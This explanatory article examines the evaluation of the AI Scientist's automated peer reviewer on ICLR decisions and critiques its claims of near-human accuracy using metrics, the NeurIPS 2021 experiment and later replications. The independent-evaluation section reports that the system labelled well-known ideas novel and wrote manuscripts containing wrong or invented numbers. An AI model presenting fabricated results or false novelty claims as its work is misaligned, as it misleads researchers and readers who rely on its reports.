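# The AI Scientist's automated reviewer and its near-human accuracy on ICLR decisions

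## How the automated reviewer works and what the 2024 test found

The AI Scientist is software that writes machine-learning research papers without a human author. The Tokyo company Sakana AI released it in August 2024 with researchers at the University of Oxford and the University of British Columbia. It runs on large language models, programs that generate text and code from written instructions. A person supplies a research area and a small working program, such as one that trains a miniature text generator on Shakespeare. The system then proposes ideas, drops any that a literature search shows are too close to existing work, edits the program to run experiments, and writes up the results as a conference paper. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Scientist*, put the cost at less than $15 a paper and the output at hundreds of papers a week. A research team can't read that many carefully,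 so Lu and colleagues also built an automated reviewer, which reads a paper, scores it and recommends acceptance or rejection. Sakana AI said it had "near-human accuracy". The company also meant the reviews to guide later ideas, but in the 2024 runs the system generated its ideas without waiting for them.

Testing an automated reviewer requires papers that are already known to have been accepted or rejected. Machine-learning researchers publish mainly at annual conferences, including NeurIPS (Neural Information Processing Systems) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). Several researchers review each submission at both conferences, and an area chair, who oversees a batch of papers, weighs the reviews and recommends a decision. Senior area chairs at NeurIPS then calibrate decisions across area chairs and help the program chairs settle the final ones, according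 to its *Reviewer Guidelines* (2022). ICLR's process is similar but more open. Its *Area Chair Guide* for the 2022 conference set aside three weeks for discussion on OpenReview, a public website, and authors could revise their papers for most of that time. NeurIPS published the reviews of a rejected paper only if its authors agreed. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026), which covers a later version of the system, describes ICLR as the only major machine-learning conference that releases all its decisions, including rejections. The test used ICLR papers for this reason, even though the automated reviewer fills in a NeurIPS form.

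### From PDF to verdict

A software library first extracts the raw text from the paper's PDF, leaving out the figures. The language model has to rely on the captions and main text for information about them, which is a handicap in a field where authors often present their main results as plots.

GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main general-purpose model, receives the paper's extracted text along with the NeurIPS review form and its guidelines. The form has fields for a summary, strengths and weaknesses, questions to the authors, limitations and ethical concerns. It also has grades from 1 to 4 for soundness, presentation and contribution, a confidence rating from 1 to 5, and an overall score from 1 to 10. On the overall scale, 4 means "borderline reject", 5 "borderline accept", 6 "weak accept" and 8 "strong accept". The model also returns an accept or reject decision, which the NeurIPS form does not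 include. The prompt instructs the model to be "critical and cautious" and, if the paper is bad or the model is unsure, to "give it bad scores and reject it".

The best-performing version of the prompt also contains one example of a finished review. Lu and colleagues took it from ICLR's (2021) guide for its 2022 reviewers, which reprints two real reviews from earlier years, one recommending acceptance and the other rejection. Details from the example can apparently carry over into the output. In the sample acceptance, a human reviewer of a paper on meta-learning (training a system to pick up new tasks quickly) asks for more detail on an "autoencoder aggregator" and for results with other types of aggregator. The automated review that Lu and colleagues print in full is of a machine-written paper on diffusion models, an unrelated technique for generating data. That review also lists an unclear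 "autoencoder aggregator" as a weakness and includes a question about types of aggregators, although their description of the paper mentions no such component.

After drafting a review, the model revises it in up to five rounds of self-reflection. In each round, it receives its own review with instructions to check it for accuracy and soundness and to improve it. It should keep to the spirit of the original review unless it finds "glaring issues", and it can stop early if nothing needs changing.

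The system produces five such reviews of each paper. Another prompt then tells the model to act as an area chair, find consensus among the five, and merge them into a single meta-review in the same format, with scores and a verdict. The usage notes for the released code, which the GitHub user ants17 reproduces in *The AI Scientist*, specify the May 2024 version of GPT-4o and a temperature of 0.1. Temperature controls how random the model's word choices are, and at 0.1 there is almost no randomness. Lu and colleagues report a cost of $0.25 to $0.50 per review. Unlike the human reviewers at ICLR, the model cannot question the authors or read their replies.

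### How to score a judge of papers

The simplest measure is accuracy, the share of papers on which the reviewer's decision matches the conference's. When the conference rejects most submissions, harsh reviewers get misleadingly high accuracy, because rejecting every paper unread would match most of its decisions.

Two error rates give a fuller picture. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of the conference's rejected papers that the judge would accept. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of its accepted papers that the judge would reject. Balanced accuracy averages the success rates on the two groups:

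balanced accuracy = ((1 − FPR) + (1 − FNR)) / 2

Balanced accuracy is the accuracy the reviewer would reach on a set with equal numbers of accepted and rejected papers. Rejecting every paper or tossing a coin would score 0.5.

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the share of accepted papers that the judge also accepts and the share of the judge's acceptances that are correct, so it is low if either share is low. It doesn't count correct rejections, so it tends to favour judges that accept papers readily.

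AUC, the area under the curve, normally measures how well a judge's scores rank papers. Each possible acceptance threshold gives a false positive rate and a share of accepted papers that the judge correctly identifies. Plotting the second against the first across all thresholds draws the curve. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen accepted paper scores higher than a randomly chosen rejected one, with ties counting as half.

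A judge that only answers yes or no has no threshold to vary, so its ROC curve has a single point between the corners (0, 0) and (1, 1), at false positive rate *f* and true positive rate *t*. Straight lines join this point to the corners. The area under the curve is a triangle of area *ft*/2 to the left of the point plus a trapezoid of area (1 − *f*)(1 + *t*)/2 to the right, which add up to (1 + *t* − *f*)/2. This equals the balanced accuracy, since *t* is 1 − FNR.

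### The result on 500 ICLR papers

Lu and colleagues ran the reviewer on 500 papers submitted to ICLR 2022 and compared its decisions with the conference's. The table gives their main results. The human row comes from a NeurIPS 2021 experiment that used different papers. A threshold of 6 means a paper counts as accepted if its overall score is 6 or more, regardless of the model's own decision.

| Judge | Balanced accuracy | Accuracy | F1 | AUC | FPR | FNR |
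|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans (NeurIPS 2021) | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.17 | 0.52 |
| Always reject | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4o, one example, own verdict | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4o, one example, threshold 6 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, own verdict | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, threshold 8 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.20 | 0.61 |
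| GPT-4o-mini, own verdict | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.11 | 0.53 | 0.01 | 0.94 |
| GPT-4o-mini, threshold 6 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.22 | 0.60 |

The test's two headline figures are 70% accuracy, close to the human 73%, and a balanced accuracy of 0.65, close to the human 0.66. They come from different decision rules, and neither rule comes close to the human figures on both measures. GPT-4o's own decisions match the conference's on 70% of papers, but they reach that figure by rejecting nearly every paper, including 76% of those ICLR accepted, and their balanced accuracy is only 0.60. The threshold of 6 raises balanced accuracy to 0.65 but lowers accuracy to 66%, seven points below the human figure.

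The language models' accuracies and error rates are consistent only if ICLR accepted about 37% of the sample, or roughly 183 of the 500 papers. On that basis, GPT-4o accepts about 57 papers when its own verdict is used, including about 44 that ICLR also accepted. With the threshold, it accepts about 210, including about 112 that ICLR accepted. The threshold therefore adds about 68 papers that ICLR accepted and 86 that it rejected. This lowers plain accuracy, which weights all 500 papers equally, but raises balanced accuracy, because 68 is a larger share of the 183 accepted papers than 86 is of the 317 rejected ones.

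The same counts imply that the model gave at least about 150 papers an overall score of 6 or higher and then marked them for rejection, even though a 6 is a weak accept on the NeurIPS scale. The instruction to reject when unsure probably accounts for some of this mismatch, though Lu and colleagues do not report a run without it. Applying the threshold in effect replaces the model's own accept-or-reject decision with one based on its score. They justify the choice of 6 as roughly the average score of accepted papers.

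On a sample with 37% accepted papers, always rejecting would score about 0.63, not the 0.59 in the table. The lower figure fits the conference as a whole. Paper Copilot's *Venue Summary* counts 1,095 accepted and 1,582 rejected papers at ICLR 2022, excluding withdrawals, which gives a rejection rate of 0.59. Against a baseline of 0.63, the thresholded reviewer's accuracy of 0.66 is a gain of three points, with a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus four points. Balanced accuracy gives clearer evidence that the scores carry information about which papers ICLR accepted, because its interval runs from 0.61 to 0.69, well above the 0.5 expected from guessing. The reviewer still misjudges nearly a third of the rejected papers and two fifths of the accepted ones.

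Lu and colleagues cite two further comparisons in the reviewer's favour, a "human-level AUC" and "superhuman F1 Scores". The AUC adds no information beyond balanced accuracy. The two are equal to within rounding in every row of their table, which indicates that they computed AUC from the final yes-or-no decisions and not from the full range of scores. The human error rates, for example, give 0.655, which the table lists as 0.66 under balanced accuracy and 0.65 under AUC. The F1 comparison, 0.57 for the reviewer against 0.49 for humans, is weak evidence because accepting every paper in the sample unread would score about 0.54. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, scores 0.55 even though it would accept 95% of the papers that ICLR rejected. A reviewer can therefore beat the human F1 by accepting more papers, without any skill at telling them apart.

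### Other models and the value of each step

When judged by its own accept-or-reject decisions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rejected almost no papers, while GPT-4o-mini, a smaller and cheaper relative of GPT-4o, accepted almost none and missed 94% of those ICLR had accepted. Their balanced accuracy was barely better than chance, at 0.52 and 0.53 respectively. Using a score threshold to decide acceptance raised both to 0.59, but Sonnet's threshold had to be set at 8, a "strong accept", because of what Lu and colleagues call a "persistent over-optimism bias". The same score can therefore mean different things from different models, and anyone who changes the underlying model has to find a new threshold. Lu and colleagues do not describe a separate set of papers for choosing thresholds. If they chose 8 based on Sonnet's results on the same 500 papers, the 0.59 somewhat overstates its accuracy. Llama 3.1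 405B, an open model from Meta, often failed to return a review in the required format.

For GPT-4o, they also tested the steps of the process by adding them one at a time. Self-reflection and the example review each raised plain accuracy under the model's own verdict by two percentage points, which is less than the margin of about three points on the accuracy figures. The example review looks less helpful by the other measures. It made the model harsher, raising the share of missed acceptances from 67% to 76%, and balanced accuracy fell from 0.61 to 0.60. The example improved balanced accuracy only with the threshold in place, from 0.63 to 0.65.

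Combining five reviews did not noticeably improve accuracy, though Lu and colleagues note that it can reduce how much results vary from one run to the next. The low temperature may be part of the reason accuracy did not improve. It makes the model's runs nearly deterministic, so five of them will mostly repeat the same mistakes, without the differences in training and blind spots that five human reviewers bring. This leaves little disagreement for a sixth run, acting as area chair, to resolve.

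## What the human figure measures and what the comparison can show

The "human" in Lu and colleagues' table is a NeurIPS committee made up of an area chair, a senior area chair and, in nearly every case, at least three reviewers. They reach one decision after reading the authors' replies.

### One paper, two committees

NeurIPS ran its 2021 experiment to find out how much its decisions depended on which reviewers a paper got. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), that year's program chairs, describe the design in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* They picked 10% of submissions at random and gave each one two area chairs and twice the usual number of reviewers. They then split these people at random into two committees, which worked under different senior area chairs and did not know that the paper had a duplicate. The chairs told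 the submitting authors about the duplicate just before the initial reviews came out and asked them to answer each set independently.

At that point 882 of the duplicated papers were still under review. Authors later withdrew 118 of them. The committees decided the remaining 764 as follows, with talks and posters all counted as acceptances:

| | Committee B accepts | Committee B rejects |
|---|---|---|
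| Committee A accepts | 99 | 107 |
| Committee A rejects | 96 | 462 |

The committees disagreed on 203 papers, or 23% of the 882. Committees accepting the same share of papers at random would have disagreed on 35%. One committee rejected about half (50.6%) of the papers that the other accepted. A smaller NeurIPS experiment in 2014 found a similar rate of disagreement, on 43 of 166 papers.

Many of the disputed papers were close calls. Area chairs could mark a decision as one that might move up or down a grade, and disagreement falls to 16% if such near misses count as agreement. The program chairs also showed the area chairs and senior area chairs of disputed papers what the other committee had written. In 48% of the answers, the chair said the paper could have gone either way. In 45% the chair stood by their own committee, and in 7% the chair thought the other one was right. Some disputes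 had a more definite cause, such as an incorrect proof that only one committee noticed. On 24 papers, each committee was unanimous and the two reached opposite decisions.

Some authors put their effort into the copy they thought more likely to succeed, which could have made the committees disagree more often. The direct effect was probably small. Authors replied only to the higher-scoring copy for 50 papers, but just two of those papers were eventually accepted, so these cases can explain few of the 203 disagreements.

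### Rebuilding the human row

Lu and colleagues got a human score from this table by treating one committee's decisions as the correct answers and marking the other committee against them. Yamada and colleagues give the counts behind the calculation, which leaves out the 118 withdrawn papers. The committees agree on 99 + 462 = 561 of the remaining 764 papers, which gives the published accuracy of 0.73.

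Balanced accuracy depends slightly on which committee supplies the answers:

- With A as the truth, B accepts 99 of 206 accepted papers (0.481) and rejects 462 of 558 rejected ones (0.828). The average is 0.654.
- With B as the truth, A accepts 99 of 195 (0.508) and rejects 462 of 569 (0.812). The average is 0.660.

The published human error rates, 0.17 and 0.52, match the version with A as the truth, but that version's balanced accuracy rounds to 0.65, not the published 0.66. Yamada and colleagues give the same 0.481 and 0.828 and still report 0.66. This may be because they compute balanced accuracy by randomly discarding papers from the larger group until the two groups are equal in size, and the random selection can easily change the result by 0.01. Their significance tests give the human figure once as 0.660 and once as 0.663.

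The one-point gap between the automated reviewer and the humans may therefore come from sampling or rounding, and it is in any case too small to detect. The reviewer's balanced accuracy has a margin of ±0.04. The human figure was published without a margin, but its margin is about the same size because the figure rests on only 206 accepted papers. With both margins combined, the automated reviewer could be anywhere from about five points worse than a committee to about five points better.

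Beygelzimer and colleagues keep withdrawn papers in their analysis because authors were more likely to withdraw after negative reviews. Counting all 118 as rejected by both committees raises human accuracy to 679/882, or 0.77, and balanced accuracy to between 0.67 and 0.68. Excluding withdrawn papers is probably closer to the ICLR test, because Lu and colleagues' always-reject baseline also matches ICLR's totals without withdrawals. Neither team published the margin on the human row, the version with B as the truth or the figures with withdrawals, but all of them can be calculated from the counts.

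In the *Nature* version of their article, Yamada and colleagues concede that the comparison "is not exact" because the two conferences received different submissions. They call it "the only possible comparison" because the 2021 experiment is the only modern one of its kind. That is true of a complete comparison, but a partial one on the same papers looks feasible. NeurIPS published both sets of reviews for every duplicated paper it accepted. These nearly 300 papers include almost all of those on which the committees disagreed. Running the automated reviewer on them would show whether its decisions match one committee's as often as the other committee's do. This test could not give a full false positive rate, since most papers that both committees rejected are still private.

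### Why agreement is not the same as being right

A reviewer more accurate than human committees could score well above the rate at which those committees agree with each other, even when the answer key is itself the decisions of a fallible committee. Suppose that each paper either deserves acceptance or does not, and that two committees each get 80% of papers right, with independent mistakes. Both are right on 64% of papers and both are wrong on 4%, so they agree on 68%. A perfect judge would agree with either committee on 80%.

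A matching score also doesn't prove equal skill, because the calculation assumes independent mistakes. For example, if a committee is right on 80% of papers and a judge repeats half of its errors, both are wrong on 10% of papers. If both are right on another 58%, they agree on 68%, as often as two committees that make independent mistakes would. But the judge is right on only 68% of papers (the 58%, plus the 10% where only the committee is wrong). A language model might share some human errors, for instance by giving too much credit to fluent writing, and the ICLR test can't distinguish shared errors from good judgment.

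The idea that each paper has a correct decision is also a simplification. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence (2021) revisited the 2014 NeurIPS experiment and attributed half of the variation in reviewers' quality scores to subjective opinion. The scores did not correlate with later citations among accepted papers, though they did among rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that the process was good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. Citations are an imperfect measure of quality, but the finding suggests that matching a conference's decisions near the top of the score range partly means matching its reviewers' tastes.

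One way around the problem is to test reviewers on deliberately planted flaws. Presentation slides from NeurIPS list subjectivity and bias in past scores as a drawback of using them to judge AI reviewers. The slides also describe an experiment at a large AI conference in which the organisers wrote a paper and three variants, each with one major error in a key contribution, and collected 79 reviews. When experimenters plant an error, they know what a careful reviewer should find, regardless of what a committee would have decided.

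### Similar balanced accuracy, different decisions

Imagine a conference with 1,000 submissions that accepts 300, close to the 32% that Paper Copilot reports for all ICLR 2022 submissions, withdrawals included. Applying the published error rates gives these results for the thresholded GPT-4o reviewer and for a second human committee:

| Judge | Papers accepted | Also accepted by the conference | Rejected by the conference | Conference acceptances missed |
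|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated reviewer | 400 | 183 | 217 | 117 |
| Second committee | 263 | 144 | 119 | 156 |

The automated reviewer and the second committee have almost the same balanced accuracy, but they would produce very different programmes. Compared with the second committee, the reviewer accepts 39 more of the papers that the conference accepted and 98 more of the papers that it rejected. A paper that the reviewer accepts has a 46% chance of being one the conference accepted, against 55% for the second committee. Someone using the reviewer to avoid missing good work might be willing to make that trade, but the extra 98 matter more to someone using it to certify that a paper has reached the conference's standard.

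Lu and colleagues interpret the reviewer's lower false negative rate, 0.39 against 0.52 for humans, to mean that it rejects fewer high-quality papers. Leniency alone lowers this rate, and the reviewer was more lenient than the NeurIPS committees. It accepted about 42% of the ICLR sample, while they accepted about 26% of the papers they decided on.

Beygelzimer and colleagues' data allow a fairer comparison. They worked out what would have happened if the committees had also accepted every rejected paper that an area chair had marked as one that could move up. The acceptance rate would have risen to 34.4% of the 882 papers and the disagreement rate to 29.4%. Without the withdrawn papers, the committees would have accepted about 40%, and the human row can be recalculated on that basis:

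| Judge | Balanced accuracy | Accuracy | F1 | FPR | FNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committees as they decided | 0.65–0.66 | 0.73 | 0.49 | 0.17–0.19 | 0.49–0.52 |
| Committees, more lenient | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.43 |
| Automated reviewer, threshold 6 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.39 |

The more lenient committees have almost the same accuracy and F1 score as the reviewer, so its seven-point deficit in accuracy and its "superhuman" advantage in F1 both disappear. Neither team published this calculation, and it is imperfect because some area chairs did not update their marks when decisions changed and the papers still come from different conferences. It does support the narrower claim that the reviewer matched ICLR's decisions about as well as one NeurIPS committee would match another at a similar acceptance rate. It also removes any basis for saying that the reviewer did better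 than humans.

### Whether the model tracks human scores better than humans do

Lu and colleagues compared scores as well as decisions. For each ICLR paper, they picked two human reviewers at random, and found a correlation of 0.14 between their scores, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The correlation between the model's score and the average of all the human scores was 0.18. They concluded that the model agrees more closely with the average reviewer than individual reviewers agree with each other.

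One number measures correlation with an average score, and the other measures correlation with a single reviewer's score. Averaging cancels out some of the individual reviewers' quirks, so almost any informed judge will correlate better with the average. The fair human comparison is between one reviewer's score and the average of the others.

A standard formula gives an estimate. Suppose that all reviewers' scores have the same spread and that every pair correlates at *r*. Averaging *k* scores leaves their covariance with another reviewer's score unchanged but shrinks the variance of the average to (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)/*k* times that of a single score. The correlation between one reviewer and the average of *k* others is therefore

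*r* / √((1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) / *k*)

If two reviewers' scores correlate at *r* = 0.14, one reviewer's score would correlate at about 0.21 with the average of three others, slightly above the model's 0.18. With 500 papers, correlations this small have a margin of error of roughly ±0.09, so the data do not establish a difference in either direction and do not support the claim that the model tracks the average better than a human would.

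The human correlation of 0.14 is also surprisingly low. In the NeurIPS experiment, the two committees' average initial scores correlated at 0.575. Under the same assumptions, that implies a correlation between individual reviewers of about 0.31 if each committee had three reviewers, or 0.25 if it had four. One NeurIPS reviewer would then correlate with the average of three others at around 0.36 to 0.42, about twice the model's figure at ICLR. This is only a rough check, because the conferences used different forms and had different submissions, but it suggests that ICLR's 0.14 is a weak standard for calling a model's scores human-like.

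### Camera-ready copies, training data and rebuttals

Lu and colleagues acknowledge that they used the original submissions of rejected papers but the camera-ready copies of accepted ones, which were the only versions they could find on OpenReview. Authors prepare the camera-ready copy after acceptance, when they have seen the reviews and may have fixed errors, added experiments or rewritten unclear passages. Some of the difference in quality that the model detected could therefore come from revisions made after acceptance. The NeurIPS committees did not have this advantage, because both judged the same submitted version of each paper.

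A camera-ready copy can also reveal the outcome. ICLR's template puts a line at the top of each page stating whether the paper is under review or published at the conference, and authors' names appear only in the published version. Lu and colleagues describe extracting the raw text of each PDF but mention no step that removes headers or names. Anyone can check what the model received in a folder of parsed papers, which is included in a copy of the released code on Hugging Face named *AI-Scientist*. GPT-4o evidently did not rely much on these clues, since its own verdicts rejected 76% of the accepted papers, and a reviewer that used the clues to identify the outcome would have been right nearly every time. A smaller effect, such as a slightly higher score for a paper with a well-known laboratory's name on it, would be much harder to rule out. Lu and colleagues suggest that later tests use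 more recent submissions from the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*.

They also concede that contamination is possible. The papers, reviews and decisions had been public for about two years when OpenAI released GPT-4o, whose training data are secret. They report a preliminary check in which language models were given the opening of an old review and came nowhere near reproducing the rest. They take this as a sign that the models had not memorised the data, but the check rules out only word-for-word recall. A model could retain none of the reviews and still associate a paper's title or method with success, because later papers cite accepted work far more often and name the conference when they do. Yamada and colleagues later ran a test on papers from 2025 and concluded that contamination had "at most, a minimal effect", but they used a different model, so their finding bears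 only indirectly on the GPT-4o result.

The lack of a rebuttal puts the automated reviewer at a disadvantage, because the decisions it has to predict reflect the authors' answers to reviewers. Lu and colleagues say they could readily add such an exchange, but it might not help much. In the NeurIPS experiment, the correlation between the two committees' average scores rose from 0.575 before the authors responded to 0.586 at the end, so the discussion barely brought the committees closer together. For accepted ICLR papers, the model also had some of the benefit of rebuttal, because it read camera-ready copies that included the authors' revisions.

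If Lu and colleagues tuned the threshold on the test papers, that is a smaller concern for GPT-4o than for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because GPT-4o's threshold of 6 can be justified independently. Paper Copilot puts the average human score at 6.6 for accepted ICLR 2022 papers and 4.7 for rejected ones, and 6 is the first whole number above the midpoint. But Lu and colleagues also compared prompts on the test papers and reported the best combination as their main result. Choosing it this way probably inflates the result slightly, and the ±0.04 margin does not account for that.

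## Repeat tests by the authors and by outsiders

The version of the automated reviewer that Yamada and colleagues describe in *Nature* (March 2026) runs on o4-mini, an OpenAI model trained to reason before it answers. It still reads only a paper's extracted text, fills in the NeurIPS form five times and merges the five reviews in the role of area chair. Yamada and colleagues dropped the example review and the rounds of self-reflection because neither clearly helped o4-mini. Showing the model the figures did not help either. The model now makes the final decision itself, with no score threshold to correct it.

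### Papers from after the training cutoff

Yamada and colleagues tested this version on 1,000 ICLR papers from 2017 to 2024 and on a second set from 2025, later than o4-mini's training data. The counts in their supplement imply that the second set also had about 1,000 papers. The last column of the table shows how accurate a reviewer would be if it rejected every paper in the same set. For the GPT-4o and human rows, those figures are calculated from the counts in the earlier sections.

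| Judge and papers | Balanced accuracy | Accuracy | F1 | FPR | FNR | Accuracy of always rejecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, threshold 6, ICLR 2022 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.63 |
| o4-mini, ICLR 2017–2024 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.17 | 0.65 |
| o4-mini, ICLR 2025 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.17 | 0.56 |
| Humans, NeurIPS 2021 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.52 | 0.73 |

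The 2025 result is the best available answer to the worry about contamination. The model could not have learnt how those papers fared, yet its balanced accuracy was still 0.66 ± 0.03. Comparing the two sets is less informative. Accuracy was three points lower on the newer papers, but the margins allow for anything from a slight gain to a loss of about eight points, so the comparison can't confirm that contamination had only a minimal effect on the older set. Sakana AI nevertheless led its announcement with the 69% from the older set, which contamination could have raised.

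The supplement names the text-extraction software and a public OpenReview dataset, but it doesn't specify whether the accepted papers in the test were original submissions or camera-ready copies. Using papers from after the cutoff doesn't remove this problem, because later revisions and publication headers can help the model with new papers as easily as with old ones.

### A much more lenient reviewer

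GPT-4o's own verdicts rejected nearly every paper. The new reviewer rejects only 17% of the papers a conference accepted, but it would accept about half of those the conference rejected. At the imaginary conference with 1,000 submissions and 300 acceptances, a reviewer with its 2025 error rates would accept 613 papers, including 364 that the conference rejected. The thresholded GPT-4o reviewer would accept 400, including 217 that the conference rejected.

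On the older set, the reviewer's accuracy of 0.65 is no better than rejecting every paper. The human committees do no better by this standard. Rejecting all 764 NeurIPS papers would have matched one committee's decisions 73% of the time, about as often as the other committee did. By balanced accuracy, both the reviewer and the committees do better than chance.

The reviewer's leniency depends heavily on the prompt. In a smaller set of trials, Yamada and colleagues added an instruction about what to do when uncertain:

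| Instruction when uncertain | Balanced accuracy | Accuracy | FPR | FNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Accept | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.88 | 0.00 |
| Reject | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.18 | 0.41 |

Yamada and colleagues concluded that neither instruction meaningfully improved the reviewer, and they left both out. That is fair by balanced accuracy, but the instruction to reject brought accuracy and the false positive rate almost exactly to the human figures, with fewer missed acceptances. With that instruction, the reviewer would have accepted about 32% of the papers, close to ICLR's 35% in that sample. This looks like the better version for certifying that a paper meets a conference's standard.

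These trials have margins of about ±0.12 on balanced accuracy, three times as wide as in the main test, so they probably used far fewer papers. The configuration Yamada and colleagues chose scored 0.77 in the trials and 0.69 on the 1,000 papers. Such a drop is common when researchers pick the best of many noisy results.

### Why "no significant difference" is not equality

Yamada and colleagues compared the reviewer with the human committees after reducing each sample to equal numbers of accepted and rejected papers. The committees scored about 0.66 in both comparisons. The reviewer scored 0.691 on the older papers (p = 0.319) and 0.660 on the 2025 papers (p = 0.921). A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two judges were equally good. High values mean that the test found no evidence of a difference, either because there is none or because the samples are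 too small to reveal it. With 20 papers per judge, for example, a test would usually find no significant difference between a NeurIPS committee and random guessing.

The range of differences that the data allow is more useful. For 2025, the comparison involves 876 papers for the reviewer and 412 for the humans. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.660 × 0.340 / 876 + 0.663 × 0.337 / 412) ≈ 0.028

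which gives a 95% interval from about six points worse than the committees to five points better. To demonstrate equivalence, the researchers would have had to decide beforehand how large a gap still counts as equal, and then show that the whole interval lies within it. This interval would fail if the limit were three points. The result rules out a large deficit, but Sakana AI's statement that the reviewer "matches human performance" is more precise than the data. The company also calls the reviewer as reliable as humans at providing review scores, although this test compared only decisions.

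The article reports one significant difference: the automated reviewer's F1 score is higher than the human score by 0.13 on the older papers and 0.17 on the newer ones. As in the 2024 test, accepting every paper would also beat the human score, with an F1 of 0.52 on the older set and 0.61 on the newer one. The reviewer's F1 rose on the 2025 papers while its balanced accuracy fell, because more of those papers were accepted. Yamada and colleagues acknowledge in the supplement that the different mix of papers could explain the gap.

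### An independent evaluation

Beel, Kan and Baumgart tested the whole 2024 system in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research* (2025), a year before the *Nature* article. They ran it with the May 2024 version of GPT-4o on a topic they chose, recommender systems that use less energy. Baumgart, a third-year computer science student, did the setup and coding. The team supplied two seed ideas and a program that trains a simple recommendation algorithm on film ratings. The system added ten more ideas.

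The system labelled all twelve ideas novel, although several were well known, such as micro-batching, a standard way of training a model on a few examples at a time. One of the seed ideas, a way of testing models called e-fold cross-validation, came from Beel's own research group. The system did not cite the group's papers on it, although they were in the database it searches.

Five of the twelve experiments failed because of coding errors. Some of the others ran but produced meaningless results. For example, the e-fold experiment was meant to compare four settings but used the same one throughout. The seven resulting manuscripts cited a median of five works, and only 5 of their 34 references dated from 2020 or later. Four manuscripts contained wrong or invented numbers, and the output still contained the placeholder "Conclusions Here".

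Beel and colleagues regard the system as a major advance in research automation, though they liken the quality of its manuscripts to the work of an unmotivated student rushing to meet a deadline. Each manuscript cost $6 in model fees and took about 3.5 hours of human work, while they would expect an undergraduate to need 20 to 40 hours. They used only one dataset, one topic and one starting program, so the failure rates could be quite different in other settings.

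The automated reviewer recommended rejecting all seven manuscripts. It rightly criticised their reliance on a single small dataset, but it overlooked the missing sections, repeated text and flawed results that Beel and colleagues considered most serious. The rejections were deserved, but they are weak evidence of good judgment because the reviewer rejects most papers.

### Nine rejections out of ten

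Beel and colleagues then gave the reviewer ten human-written papers from OpenReview, five accepted and five rejected. It rejected nine, but their account of which nine is inconsistent. They say that humans had accepted four of the nine, but also that humans had rejected the only paper the reviewer accepted, which would mean it rejected all five accepted papers. The reviewer made six correct decisions if the first statement is right and four if the second is, for a balanced accuracy of 0.6 or 0.4.

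They describe an accept-or-reject recommendation and mention no score threshold, so they probably used the model's own verdict. Their result is close to what we would expect from the error rates Lu and colleagues published for that verdict. With five accepted and five rejected papers, GPT-4o would accept 1.4 on average and would reject nine or ten in about 58% of such tests. With the threshold of 6, it would accept 4.6 on average and would reject nine or ten in only about 2% of tests. In Yamada and colleagues' later trials, GPT-4o again rejected 88% of accepted papers when it made the decision itself.

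The ten papers therefore confirm a known bias and do not contradict the balanced accuracy of 0.65, which depends on the threshold. They also show what users get if they follow the reviewer's recommendation as it stands. Beel and colleagues infer a "misalignment with human judgment" as well, but ten papers are too few to establish that. A reviewer that misses half of accepted papers on average would still miss at least four of five accepted papers in nearly one test in five.

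### Later reviewers tested on ICLR

Jiang and Ng, in *Get detailed AI feedback on your research paper (free!)*, describe the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, a tool that searches for related work before writing a review and scores the paper on seven qualities, including originality and soundness. They combined the seven scores into an overall score using weights fitted to human scores on 150 ICLR 2025 submissions. On another 147 submissions, the tool's score had a rank correlation of 0.42 with one human reviewer's score, compared with 0.41 between two human reviewers.

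This comparison is fairer than Lu and colleagues' 0.18 and 0.14, because both of its figures measure agreement with a single reviewer. Its human figure is also about three times their 0.14, which adds to the doubts about that baseline. But with 147 papers the margin of error is roughly ±0.14, so this test can't show that human and automated reviewers agree equally well with a single reviewer either.

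The tool did worse at predicting acceptance. Its scores had an AUC of 0.75, against 0.84 for one human reviewer's score. Jiang and Ng point out that the human score has an unfair advantage because the conference used it to decide. The NeurIPS experiment avoids this problem because neither committee saw the other's reviews.

Data from ICLR 2026 partly avoid this problem, because some of the conference's reviews appear to have been AI-generated, so area chairs saw both kinds of score. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) compares how well human and AI scores predicted decisions. On 8,015 papers with at least one review of each kind, the average human score had an AUC of 0.822 and the average AI score 0.710. On 1,850 papers with at least two of each, the gap was smaller, at 0.798 against 0.751. Human scores were the better predictor in both samples, though area chairs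 may have discounted reviews they suspected were AI-generated.

*ReviewerToo* (Sahu, Larochelle and colleagues, 2025) reports a much higher accuracy for its automated reviewer, which matched the decision on 81.8% of 1,963 ICLR 2025 submissions, against 83.9% for the average human reviewer. The system gives one open model several personas, such as a theorist and an empiricist, then merges their reviews after checking their claims against the paper. The best individual personas reached about 70%, so combining reviews helped here, perhaps because the personas differ more from one another than GPT-4o's five nearly identical runs did.

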